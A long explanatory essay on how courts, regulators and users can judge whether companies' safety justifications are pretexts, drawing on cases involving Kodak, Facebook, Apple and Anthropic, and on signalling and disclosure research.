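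The 83% doesn't measure how many people think platforms use safety as a pretext for making money, because Pew did not ask why platforms would censor anyone. People could have answered "likely" whether they thought YouTube buried political videos to please advertisers or because its employees were left-wing. The question also covered only political viewpoints, so people who suspected Tumblr of banning pornography to please Apple had no reason to mention it.

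More recent surveys don't fill the gap. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69% of adults thought social media companies had too much political power in June 2026, down from the 78% that Anderson reported for 2024. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that substantial shares think these companies intentionally keep news from the public. Again, people could suspect political motives, commercial ones or both.

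Suspicions of political bias and of commercial motives call for different tests. A researcher can test for political bias by comparing how a platform treats similar posts from opposing sides. A platform could pass that test and still remove harmless posts from both sides to please its advertisers. Detecting this requires checking whether removals more closely match what advertisers dislike or what hurts people. Either test would be hard to interpret in Meta's case, because a company that adjusts its rules to suit whoever is in power may look politically biased while acting entirely for money.

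## How courts and regulators decide whether a safety reason is a pretext

A court can order a company to hand over its emails and can question its executives under oath, which gives it evidence customers don't have about what managers discussed before they acted. The best-known American procedure for weighing a stated reason against such evidence comes from an employment case, the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

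Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He thought the company was racist, and in protest he and others stalled their cars on the roads to its plant at the morning shift change. When it advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied. The company turned him down, citing the protests, and he sued for discrimination. The justices set out three steps for such cases:

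1. The plaintiff shows facts that make discrimination plausible. Green belonged to a racial minority, was qualified and was rejected, and the company went on looking for mechanics.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The plaintiff gets a chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

The second step is easy for the employer, which has to produce some evidence of its reason but doesn't have to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 that in the third step the plaintiff must show that the reason was probably not the true one. Blocking the roads to a factory is an obvious reason not to hire someone, so Green's case depended on the third step. The justices thought the most relevant evidence at his retrial, which he lost, would be whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious.

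A plaintiff can also prove that a stated reason is false without proving what the real one was. In a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court case, the trial judge had found that an employer's stated reasons for demoting and firing a Black supervisor were not the real ones, but thought the motive might have been personal dislike rather than race. The justices held that a court may infer discrimination from a false reason but doesn't have to. Similarly, a hotel that falsely cites infection risk may be hiding a broken laundry rather than a plan to save money.

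Disputes over safety rarely follow these exact steps, but the evidence is much the same.

### Kodak's spare parts

Kodak sold photocopiers and repaired them. After independent firms began repairing its machines too, Kodak made it hard for them to get spare parts, and 18 of the firms sued under antitrust law. Kodak defended itself partly on quality grounds, arguing that customers would blame its machines for breakdowns caused by bad repairs.

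In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found enough reason to doubt Kodak's defence, that customers would blame its machines for independents' bad repairs, to send the case to trial. Some customers preferred the independents' work. Kodak also sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, even though they could make bad repairs too. And Kodak argued elsewhere in the case that its customers were shrewd enough to work out what a copier would cost over its lifetime, in which case they could presumably tell a bad machine from a bad repair.

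The timing is weaker evidence of pretext than it looks. Kodak restricted the parts once it had competitors, which fits a commercial motive. The timing also fits a concern about independent repairs, since that concern would not have arisen until someone was doing them.

A jury found against Kodak in 1995, and an appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 1997. By then Kodak was also arguing that it had been protecting its patents. Only 65 of the thousands of parts in its machines were patented, and its parts manager testified that patents had not crossed his mind when the policy began. A reason that nobody thought of at the time can't have influenced the decision, however good it is. It is harder to tell whether the jurors thought the quality defence was a pretext, because juries don't explain their verdicts. They may have thought Kodak insincere, or sincere but not entitled to shut out its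 competitors.

### Safety arguments against independent repair

Manufacturers of phones, appliances and other products still use Kodak's argument, now with more emphasis on safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, examined it in a report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix* (2021). Manufacturers told the agency that untrained people could get shocks from microwave ovens or puncture lithium batteries, and that a badly repaired smoke alarm might fail years later.

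The FTC asked for data on injuries. The manufacturers cited a single incident, from 2011, in which a phone overheated on an Australian aircraft because a loose screw had pierced its battery, probably after an unauthorised repair. The FTC pointed out that new phones catch fire too, as Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 did in 2016. Microsoft reported at least 12 cases of serious overheating caused by substandard power supplies, but these damaged devices and injured no one. In a survey by two equipment trade associations, 54% of dealers who had recently serviced modified equipment had seen changes that removed or disabled safety features. The FTC discounted the survey because modifying a machine isn't the same as repairing it.

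It also compared electronics with cars, which are heavier and faster and carry petrol, yet are repaired by independent garages every day. It listed ways to make repairs safer without restricting who does them. One common type of battery cell comes in a single size but six chemistries, and using the wrong one can start a fire, so manufacturers could print the chemistry on the label. They could also publish their repair manuals with warnings in them, since withholding the manuals may make independent repairs more dangerous.

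The FTC found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications, which is weaker than finding that they were pretexts. The agency had invited comments and data instead of demanding internal documents, and it wrote that it was examining the effect of the restrictions, not anyone's intent. It also lacked good evidence that independent repairs were as safe as authorized ones. A spokesman for the electronics industry said he knew of no study comparing the two.

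Still, the lack of data is evidence against the manufacturers. A company that restricted repairs because people were getting hurt would probably have counted the injuries. Its lawyers might have advised against publishing the count, but doing so here would have helped the company's case.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why they were seeing them. Clark (2021), a Facebook manager, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the extension also collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it. He added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program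 under the FTC Order", referring to a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over earlier privacy violations.

Many readers took this to mean that the FTC had left Facebook no choice. A company spokesman soon told Wired that the order was not the reason for the ban, and that the researchers had broken rules in the privacy programme that the order required. Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest. Clark's wording had been vague enough to fit both of Facebook's explanations, so the company may have exaggerated its reason more than changed it.

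Outsiders could check the privacy claim because the researchers had published the extension's code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends, as it describes in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. The people who hadn't consented may have been the advertisers. Mozilla supported the research and wasn't neutral, but anyone who doubted its reviewers could read the code.

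The ban also did little for privacy. The extension ran in the volunteers' browsers, so it kept working. The researchers instead lost access for another project, which analysed advertising data that Facebook itself supplied.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Accountable Tech's *Open Letter to Congress on NYU Researchers* (2021), from a group that campaigns against the big platforms, says the ban came hours after Facebook learned the researchers were studying its role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. But according to Clark, Facebook had objected to the extension in the summer of 2020, before its launch, and had sent a formal demand that October. So the company didn't invent its objection in August 2021, though the study could explain why it imposed the ban that day.

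Facebook had also offered the researchers a dataset that Clark called more comprehensive than their own. It covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out advertisements seen by fewer than 100 people, so it could not replace an extension that was still collecting data.

Nobody ruled on Facebook's motive. Levine wrote that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims", but that settling such disputes was not the FTC's job. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* gives the view of someone who had discussed the issue with Facebook employees for years and thought the company weighed privacy risks along with its reputation and finances. That seems the most likely explanation. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic passed users' data to a political consultancy, Facebook's staff had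 good reason to be nervous about researchers. But the ban matched the privacy risk poorly, which suggests that they had other concerns too.

### Apple's App Store, in 2021 and 2025

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps. Apple let people install apps only from its own store, where it reviewed each one, and took up to 30% of what users spent on digital goods. Apple said this control kept out malware and fraud.

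In Epic's lawsuit against Apple, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted in 2021 that security was a real reason for Apple to control how people got their apps. Apple had given that reason since before its App Store opened. In 2007 Steve Jobs wrote that the company wanted to let in outside developers while protecting users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. Epic suggested less restrictive measures, such as the lighter checks Apple uses on Macs, but couldn't show that they would work as well at a similar cost. In 2023 an appeals court agreed that Apple's security reason was not a pretext.

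The judge accepted Apple's security justification even though she thought one of its executives had been "stretching the truth." He had testified that Macs had far more malware than iPhones, but he had no data comparing them.

Apple lost part of the case when the judge found that its "anti-steering" rules, which kept developers from pointing customers to other ways of paying, were unlawful under California's unfair competition law, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). She ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple did so in 2024 but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026) reports. Developers also had to pay a separate payment processor, so they saved little or nothing. Anyone who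 tapped a link saw a full-screen warning that Apple wasn't responsible for the privacy or security of the purchase.

Epic went back to court, and this time the judge read what Apple's managers had written to each other. One employee had recommended the phrase "external website" for the warning because it sounded scary and executives would love it. Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued against the commission, but Tim Cook, the chief executive, had sided with the finance team. A finance executive testified that Apple had settled on its fee in January 2024, but the documents showed it had done so in July 2023. In April 2025 the judge ruled that Apple had deliberately disobeyed her order and that the finance executive had lied under oath. She barred Apple from charging any commission on the links.

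The warning could have been sincere, since some outside payment pages are fraudulent. But an app that sells shoes could already take a customer's card details without showing such a warning, and Apple had no commission to lose on those sales.

Apple appealed. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding but would let Apple charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary", according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. The Supreme Court took the case in June 2026. It will decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the conduct in dispute, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The US government supports neither side but shares Apple's doubts about the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs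 show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-1311* (2026), lists oral argument for 11 January 2027. Because the order had not mentioned commissions, Apple could win without persuading anyone that it meant the warning to protect people.

### Apple's tracking prompt in France

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users, through a window Apple designed, for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple says this protects privacy. Apple also sells advertising, and apps that earn less from advertisers may start charging for subscriptions, on which Apple can take a commission.

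France's competition authority refused to block the window before its launch, but in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for how the window had worked up to July 2023. The authority did not dispute the aim of protecting privacy, but objected that Apple's window did not satisfy French privacy law, so app makers had to show a second one of their own. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. Apple's own apps at first personalised advertising without asking permission, for which the French privacy regulator fined the company separately, and later asked only once. The privacy regulator had also advised that, with modest changes, a single window would be enough.

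France's competition authority concluded that Apple's system was neither necessary nor proportionate, without having to decide whether Apple's managers cared about privacy. Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98 million.

### Five tests and a hard case

Judges and regulators relied on the same few kinds of evidence in these cases. Each can suggest a pretext, and each can also mislead.

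| What to examine | What suggests a pretext | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records from the time | Nobody mentioned safety until later | People discussed it but didn't write it down |
| Similar cases | The company accepts the same risk where it has nothing to gain by acting | The cases differ in a way outsiders can't see |
| Later explanations | The reason changes after someone disproves it | The first spokesperson got it wrong |
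| Timing | The measure follows a threat to revenue | The danger arrived at the same moment |
| Less restrictive measures | The company rejected one that was equally safe but less profitable | It would have cost more or worked less well |

Suppose a hotel chain bans food couriers from its buildings, saying that thieves have posed as couriers to reach the bedrooms. Guests who want dinner must now go out or order room service. A rival restaurant sues, and the court obtains the chain's records:

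- In March, after two thefts, the head of security asks the board to make couriers leave food at reception.
- In April, the finance director estimates that this would add $0.4 million a year to room service sales, and that a complete ban would add $3 million.
- In May, the board adopts the complete ban. The minutes mention both memos but not which one persuaded anybody.
- Florists can still take flowers upstairs.
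- The ban also covers ten hotels that have no kitchen and sell no room service.
- When guests complain, the chain adds that delivered food may be unhygienic.

The hygiene reason is a pretext, as Kodak's patent justification was, because nobody had thought of it in May. The thefts are a more credible reason, because they happened and the head of security proposed a response before anyone had calculated what it might earn. The exemption for florists counts against the chain, since a thief could pose as a florist, although none has so far. The chain also applies the rule at hotels without kitchens, which counts in its favour unless the board simply wanted one rule everywhere.

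Leaving food at reception would have kept couriers out of the corridors just as effectively as the ban. Safety therefore explains why couriers can't go upstairs, but the records contain no safety reason for turning them away at reception. The chain did have a commercial reason, worth $2.6 million a year. A careful judge would have to find that safety was probably a pretext for turning couriers away at reception, but not for keeping them from going upstairs.

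The restaurant will probably lose if the law requires it to prove that safety played no real part in the decision. If it only has to prove that a less restrictive measure would have protected guests equally well, it should win, provided the chain is powerful enough for competition law to apply.

### Why judges often ask whether a measure is justified

Discrimination law has to look at motive because it forbids acting on certain motives. McDonnell Douglas could lawfully refuse to hire Green for blocking its roads but not for being Black, and the refusal would have looked the same either way. Most safety disputes are about a measure's effects, which don't depend on motive. Whatever the manufacturer's motive, a restriction on spare parts costs customers the same amount and a battery label prevents the same number of fires.

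A measure is also easier to judge than a motive. The members of the hotel chain's board may each have had different reasons for the ban, but a court can still compare it with leaving food at reception. The company usually has the best data on the danger, so it makes sense to require it to justify the measure instead of requiring its opponents to prove its motive. If everything depended on motive, companies would soon learn to keep embarrassing motives out of their emails, as Apple's managers could have done by discussing the scary wording in person.

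A ruling on the measure may not help people decide whether to believe the company next time, because a company can win or lose whether or not its safety reason was sincere.

### What users can check for themselves

Ordinary users can't demand a company's emails, but they can apply most of the other tests. Any user could have asked the questions that three members of the U.S. Senate (2021) sent Zuckerberg the day after Levine wrote to him, although a company is more likely to answer a senator. The senators asked whether the people who hadn't consented were ordinary users or advertisers, what evidence Facebook had that the extension exposed anyone's personal information, and whether Facebook could have authorised the research while complying with the FTC's order.

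A user can save a company's first announcement and compare it with later ones. The dates of related events, such as a rival's product launch or a family's lawsuit, are often public too. Comparing similar cases may be the most useful test, because it needs no cooperation from the company. An iPhone owner who had bought shoes in one app and tapped an outside payment link in another could have noticed that only the link came with a warning. Users will find it harder to judge a less restrictive measure, since they may not know what it would cost or how well it would work, but they can propose one and see whether the company explains why it would be inadequate.

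Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public, as happened with Apple's, but usually years after the decision. Until then, a user who already dislikes a company should be careful with these tests. Almost any company will fail at least one of the five, and people seldom look for comparison cases such as the hotels without kitchens.

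## What companies can show through costly commitments and disclosure

A hotel that stops changing towels to prevent infection and one that stops to save money can both leave a card in the room citing infection. For customers to believe a sincere company without waiting for its internal emails to come out in court, it has to say or do something that an insincere company would not.

### When words alone are enough

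Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A receptionist who says that the lift is broken gains nothing by lying, so guests take the stairs. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything when interests are fully shared, but talk is no more informative than "babbling" when they are directly opposed.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the interests of a speaker and listeners only partly align. A speaker who wants listeners to overreact slightly can credibly say only roughly where a figure lies, because listeners would expect an exact figure to be exaggerated.

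Suppose a hotel pool's danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, and guests are as careful as they think the danger warrants. The manager, who worries about lawsuits, wants them to be 0.1 more careful than that. Under the model's usual assumptions, guests can believe only two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. They respond with care levels of 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the manager wants a care level of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the manager has no reason to lie when the danger is above or below 0.3. If the manager wanted guests to be at least 0.25 more careful than the danger warrants, they would learn nothing from the warning.

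A safety justification includes a claim about danger and a claim about motive. A hotel and its guests share some interest in getting the first claim right, since neither wants an accident. But every hotel wants guests to think it is sincere, whatever its real motive, so guests learn almost nothing about that motive from the words "because we care". This may partly explain why many Americans accept AI leaders' warnings but don't trust the leaders.

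### Speaking against one's own interest

People find speakers more convincing when they seem to be arguing against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read a newspaper interview about the courts with either a convicted criminal or a respected public official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter ones.

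Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. Listeners may think the speaker's background has produced a one-sided view, or that the speaker is telling the audience what it wants to hear. A written speech in favour of protecting the environment changed more participants' minds when they had expected the speaker to side with business. Speakers who seemed to be pleasing their audience came across as less sincere.

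Arguing against its own interest makes a company more credible only if people know where that interest lies. A criminal clearly doesn't benefit from harsher sentences, but an AI company that calls its own model dangerous may lose customers or attract them, as the dispute over Mythos showed. Admitting that its safeguards failed a test is much more clearly against its interest.

It can also help to compare what a company tells audiences that want to hear different things. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Both statements could be true, since a dangerous technology can be valuable. But people who have heard only the warning don't know how much the company expects to earn from the technology.

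### What makes an action a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains costly signals with an example about education. Some workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful in the example, but a unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5, because they find it easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. More productive workers get the schooling because it leaves them with 1.25, compared with 1 if they skip it. Less productive workers would be left with only 0.5, so they skip it, and employers can then identify the more productive workers by their schooling.

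An expensive commitment is credible only if it is harder for insincere companies to bear and visible to the people it is meant to convince. Safety measures often fail the first condition, because a measure that saves money, such as a hotel cutting back on towels, costs an insincere company nothing to imitate. Company size also matters, because a sacrifice that would ruin a small company may be trivial for a large one, in which case it shows wealth more than sincerity.

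Productive workers in Spence's model get higher pay for their schooling, so a signal can still work when it brings a reward, depending on how large the reward is. Suppose sprinklers cost a hotel $300,000. A sincere owner would pay $200,000 just to make guests safer, while an insincere owner would pay nothing for that. Both also count the extra bookings they expect from impressed guests.

| Expected extra bookings | Sincere owner | Insincere owner | What the sprinklers show |
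| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 | Doesn't install | Doesn't install | Nobody installs them |
| $200,000 | Installs | Doesn't install | The owner is sincere |
| $400,000 | Installs | Installs | Nothing about sincerity |

A costly act can win customers and still be good evidence of sincerity, as long as an insincere company would have expected to lose by it. Its value as evidence depends on what the company expected when it decided, which may be very different from what it eventually gained.

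### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

In February 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that AI was not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in charge. Earlier that day, a Pentagon spokesman had said that the department wanted neither use. The spokesman had given Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Otherwise the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger national security.

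Anthropic held out, and the government carried out its threat. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual sales at the early 2026 rate, so losing it would have been a fairly weak signal.

The designation threatened to cost far more. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing in which the finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Four days earlier, Amodei (2026) had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei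 was describing what the designation legally covered and Rao was allowing for nervous customers who might read it more broadly. But Anthropic also had reasons to emphasise the damage in court, where it was suing to have the designation lifted, and to reassure its customers.

The refusal also won customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the deadline, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up in the following week (Fortune, 2026). If 3% of 7 million new users paid $20 a month for a year (the 3% is a guess), that week's sign-ups would bring in about $50 million. It would take 40 such weeks to make up for losing $2 billion. The publicity may also have attracted business customers, who are worth much more, so the gain could be much larger.

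Anthropic could not have counted on any of this when it refused, though it may have hoped for some of it. Amodei wrote in November that responsible practices had drawn many recruits to the company, and sometimes customers too. Still, the Pentagon had announced the penalty in advance, while the reward was uncertain. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. A company that cared only about money would probably have signed.

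The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cared about those two uses. It is weaker evidence of the company's motives when it had little to lose, such as when it withheld Mythos while short of servers. The next AI company to refuse a military contract will know that Claude's downloads rose after Anthropic's refusal, so its own refusal will be weaker evidence of concern about how its models are used.

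The consequences for Anthropic also lasted. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. But the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other (*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, ABC News, 2026).

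Slingshot Strategies found that some respondents in its spring poll treated the government's blacklisting of Anthropic as "validation rather than punishment", and one 79-year-old woman said the company's ethics made her more interested in using Claude. This makes sense in signalling terms, because the Pentagon had no wish to help Anthropic's marketing, and punishing the company made the consequences of refusing public.

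The poll can't show how common this view was, because Slingshot Strategies gives no percentage for it. Its question described Anthropic's refusal and blacklisting, then asked what people thought about AI in war, so respondents didn't have to say whether Anthropic was sincere. The question also left out the Pentagon's statement that it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had refused.

### The pledge to pause

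Two days before the refusal, Anthropic had given its critics evidence for the opposite view. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that unilateral commitment.

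Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models became this capable, and they weren't.
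- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, an executive gave a blunter reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

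A sincere company might well drop the pledge for these reasons, since by pausing alone it could lose its influence without making anyone safer. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a pledge to act alone is only worth making if it still applies when others don't follow. Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected more help from governments.

The pledge was never much of a signal, because a company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to pause. Anthropic says it met the stricter standard that it activated in May 2025 "at reasonable costs", and it changed the policy before reaching the levels whose standards might have been unaffordable. That resembles hotel D, which would act for safety alone but not at a loss. A pledge is a better signal if breaking it is expensive. A hotel could promise to keep its pool closed until an inspector approves it, and sign a contract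 to pay a charity $1 million if it opens the pool early. An owner who planned to open early would have a strong reason not to sign.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such pledges by AI companies worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

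In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called the company "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. On Anthropic's safety pledges, the statement says only that the company "quietly weakened" them, but the Center's accompanying announcement cites the dropped commitments to pause. The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published a long explanation of the new policy, but it talks about restructuring and "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never plainly says that the pledge to pause is gone.

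At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, "primarily" to improve the model's security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes it. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a real sacrifice. Unlike the old pledge, the delay was already under way, according to Anthropic.

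But outsiders can't see it. One reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Training schedules written before the decision, and records of how the company used its chips in December, would help answer this. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. If so, the announcement is some evidence that the pause was real, because lying would be risky. Anthropic's stock market listing adds to that risk, since investors can sue a public company that misleads them.

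Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level of self-improvement, in which case the waiting periods add up to 84 days. A commitment that gives up so little is also weak evidence that safety is the motive, though Anthropic called it only "a first small step".

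Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That seems right, given the events of February.

### When silence is bad news

A company can also disclose facts that others can check. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that if a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, buyers should assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable.

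Suppose there are ten hotels, one with each fire inspection score from 1 to 10, and each can choose whether to show guests its certificate. If guests assumed that hotels showing no certificate were average, at 5.5, every hotel with a 6 or better would show its own. The remaining hotels would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. That would leave an average of 2, so the hotel with a 3 would show its certificate, followed by the one with a 2. Only the worst hotel would have nothing to gain by showing its score, so guests could infer that a hotel showing no certificate had scored a 1.

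This is the opposite of the earlier example, where the silent companies were more likely to be sincere. The result changes because companies here show a certificate, whereas in that example they gave a reason that nobody could check.

The argument holds only if guests know that the hotel has a score and disclosure has no other drawbacks. Safety justifications often meet neither condition. OpenAI may never have counted how many harmless messages its safety router moved, so its silence could mean that the number was bad or that there was no number. A company may also have a good reason to keep its exact rules secret, because publishing them would help people evade them. An insincere company can use either explanation to excuse its silence.

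Voluntary disclosure also depends on people being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that people were less skeptical of silent senders than they should have been. A company can therefore benefit from withholding a bad number even when, in theory, it shouldn't.

### Explaining removals on Reddit and in Europe

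Many platforms have tried a more modest form of disclosure, telling users why their posts were removed. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been taken down. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

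In a companion study of about 32 million Reddit posts, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explanations were associated with lower odds of a user's later posts being removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than automated ones, which suggests that users benefited from learning the rule, whether or not they sensed a well-meaning person behind it. Neither study was an experiment, and moderators may have explained themselves more often to users who were easier to deal with.

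Reddit is also a favourable case for explanations, because volunteers do most of the moderating and earn nothing from a removal, so users have little reason to suspect a commercial interest. A clear explanation might do less for someone who thinks YouTube is trying to please its advertisers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and platforms above a certain size must also send these statements to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that the platforms filled in the form very differently and that many entries were inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all at X. The companies describe their own decisions, so the number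 of entries doesn't show that they are accurate.

A more basic obstacle to detecting pretexts is that most entries in the database show which rule a post broke, but not why the platform has that rule. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) found that platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms of service and seldom the law. If the database had existed in 2018, Tumblr could have truthfully reported every removal as a breach of its ban on adult content without disclosing any role Apple or Verizon played in the ban.

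### How admitting a conflict of interest can backfire

A company could also admit what it stands to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of such admissions. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, read a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at it closely, and then guessed the coins' value. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In one version, participants knew that their adviser wanted a high guess.

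| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The guessers did discount the advice more when they knew about the conflict, going $6.02 below the suggestion on average instead of $3.35. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the guesses still ended up higher. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discounting they expected, and also felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

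A hotel that admits to saving money on towels could likewise overstate the danger of infection, now that guests know about the laundry bill. The comparison isn't exact, because the advisers in the experiment were students who would never deal with the same person again, while a hotel has a reputation to protect. But the guessers knew which way their adviser was biased and had to guess by how much, which suggests that a hotel would help guests more by publishing the amount it saved than by saying only that it also benefits.

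### What to disclose

The most useful disclosures help outsiders tell whether a company acted for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI's safety router is an example because much of the argument about it came from missing information.

| Disclosure | What would support a safety reason | What would suggest a pretext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria set in advance | The router moves the kinds of message the company announced | The criteria spread to whatever is expensive to answer |
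| Error rates | The company has counted the harmless messages it moved and the people in danger it missed | It has counted neither |
| Savings made | The measure costs money, or saves too little to matter | The savings match a target that the company had already set |
| Alternatives rejected | The company considered a notice or an opt-out and explains why each would protect fewer people | It rejected a measure that was just as safe and saved less |
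| Conditions for lifting the measure | It ends when the ordinary model handles distress equally well | It ends when it starts to cost money |

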